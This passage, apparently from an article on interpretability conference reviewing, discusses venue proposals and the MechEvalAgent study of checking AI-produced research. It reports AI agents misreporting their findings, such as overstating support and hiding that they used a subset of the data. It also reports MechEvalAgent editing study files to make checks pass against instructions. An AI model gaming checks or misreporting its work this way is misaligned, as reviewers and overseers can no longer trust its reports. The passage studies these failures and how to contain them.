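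Another proposal is to create separate venues for AI-assisted safety research. Researchers could share useful findings there without claiming to have written every word, and other workshops would have a clear reason to turn such papers away. But someone who wants a recognised publication would have little reason to choose a separate venue. These venues would still need reviewers, unless they published everything and left readers to sort through it.

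A standalone interpretability conference would solve a different problem, the lack of space. The workshop's chairs calculated that two more doublings would take it to about 3,200 submissions, roughly as many as ICLR had in 2022. For now, the workshop also has to compete for a place at a larger conference. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report that ICML chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 proposals in 2025. They also had to consider whether a returning workshop should make way for a new group.

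An independent conference could choose its own dates, set its own quotas and give full credit for replications, but it would draw on the same overstretched reviewers. If it offered archival publication, acceptance would be worth more than a workshop poster, and that would probably attract even more weak papers. A separate conference could also isolate the field just as other machine learning researchers have started to read its work. BlackboxNLP and the New England meeting already provide more specialised venues, so expanding those would be an easier first step.

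### Checking research done by AI agents

Hullman argues that conferences should run their own tested AI checks, such as whether the code reproduces the main results, and leave people to judge whether a paper is new and important. Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago has been developing such checks for mechanistic interpretability. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called the field "a dream problem for research agents" because most experiments run entirely on a computer and many claims can be tested by changing the model. Tan said that agents could already run the experiments, so the bottleneck was now reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it.

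In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a study's report and runs its code. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the experiments can be repeated, and whether the findings extend to new models or data. They tested it on 30 studies, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. Half of the AI-produced studies repeated published work, and the other half investigated open-ended questions.

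In one study, an AI agent looked for the indirect object circuit and concluded that its results strongly supported its hypothesis. But its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means that on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full dataset. A third agent claimed to have found an important circuit, although removing it did less damage than removing random parts of the model.

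Studies by people had faults too. MechEvalAgent couldn't open one notebook from the study of how language models track characters' beliefs because the file was missing a closing bracket. This makes part of the study harder to repeat but doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

Three of the researchers checked the same studies by hand, using the same checklist. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures they identified, and reported 51 more. Its results matched theirs on more than 80% of the checks overall, compared with about 45% for a version that couldn't run the code. The researchers took 2.2 hours per study on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for studies by AI agents and about an hour for those by people. At 2.2 hours each, checking the 742 workshop papers that went to review would take more than 1,600 hours.

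The 51 extra failures probably exaggerate MechEvalAgent's advantage. The researchers ran it three times on each study and counted a failure if any run reported one, but only one person checked each study. Some of the disagreements concerned minor matters, such as whether repeated code was redundant. The people who judged the agent's work had also helped to build it.

MechEvalAgent also needs supervision. In early runs it sometimes edited a study's files to make a check pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked changes to catch this. A conference that used such a tool would still need people to verify the faults it reported, though checking a specific line of code takes much less time than repeating a whole study.
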